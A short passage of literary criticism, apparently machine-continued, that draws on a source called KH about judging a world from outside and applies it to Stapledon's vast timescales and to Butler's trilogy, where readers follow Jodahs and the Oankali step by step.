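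KH also warns against judging a world from outside. People who badly want a family may be indifferent when asked whether the universe should contain a person like them who has one. Stapledon's readers view two billion years from outside, which may likewise make them indifferent to extinction.

A long novel can do a little of what KH recommends by taking readers through a change one decision at a time, as Butler does over three books. Readers who end up on Jodahs's side have followed every step, but still can't easily tell whether they have come to understand the Oankali or have only got used to them.
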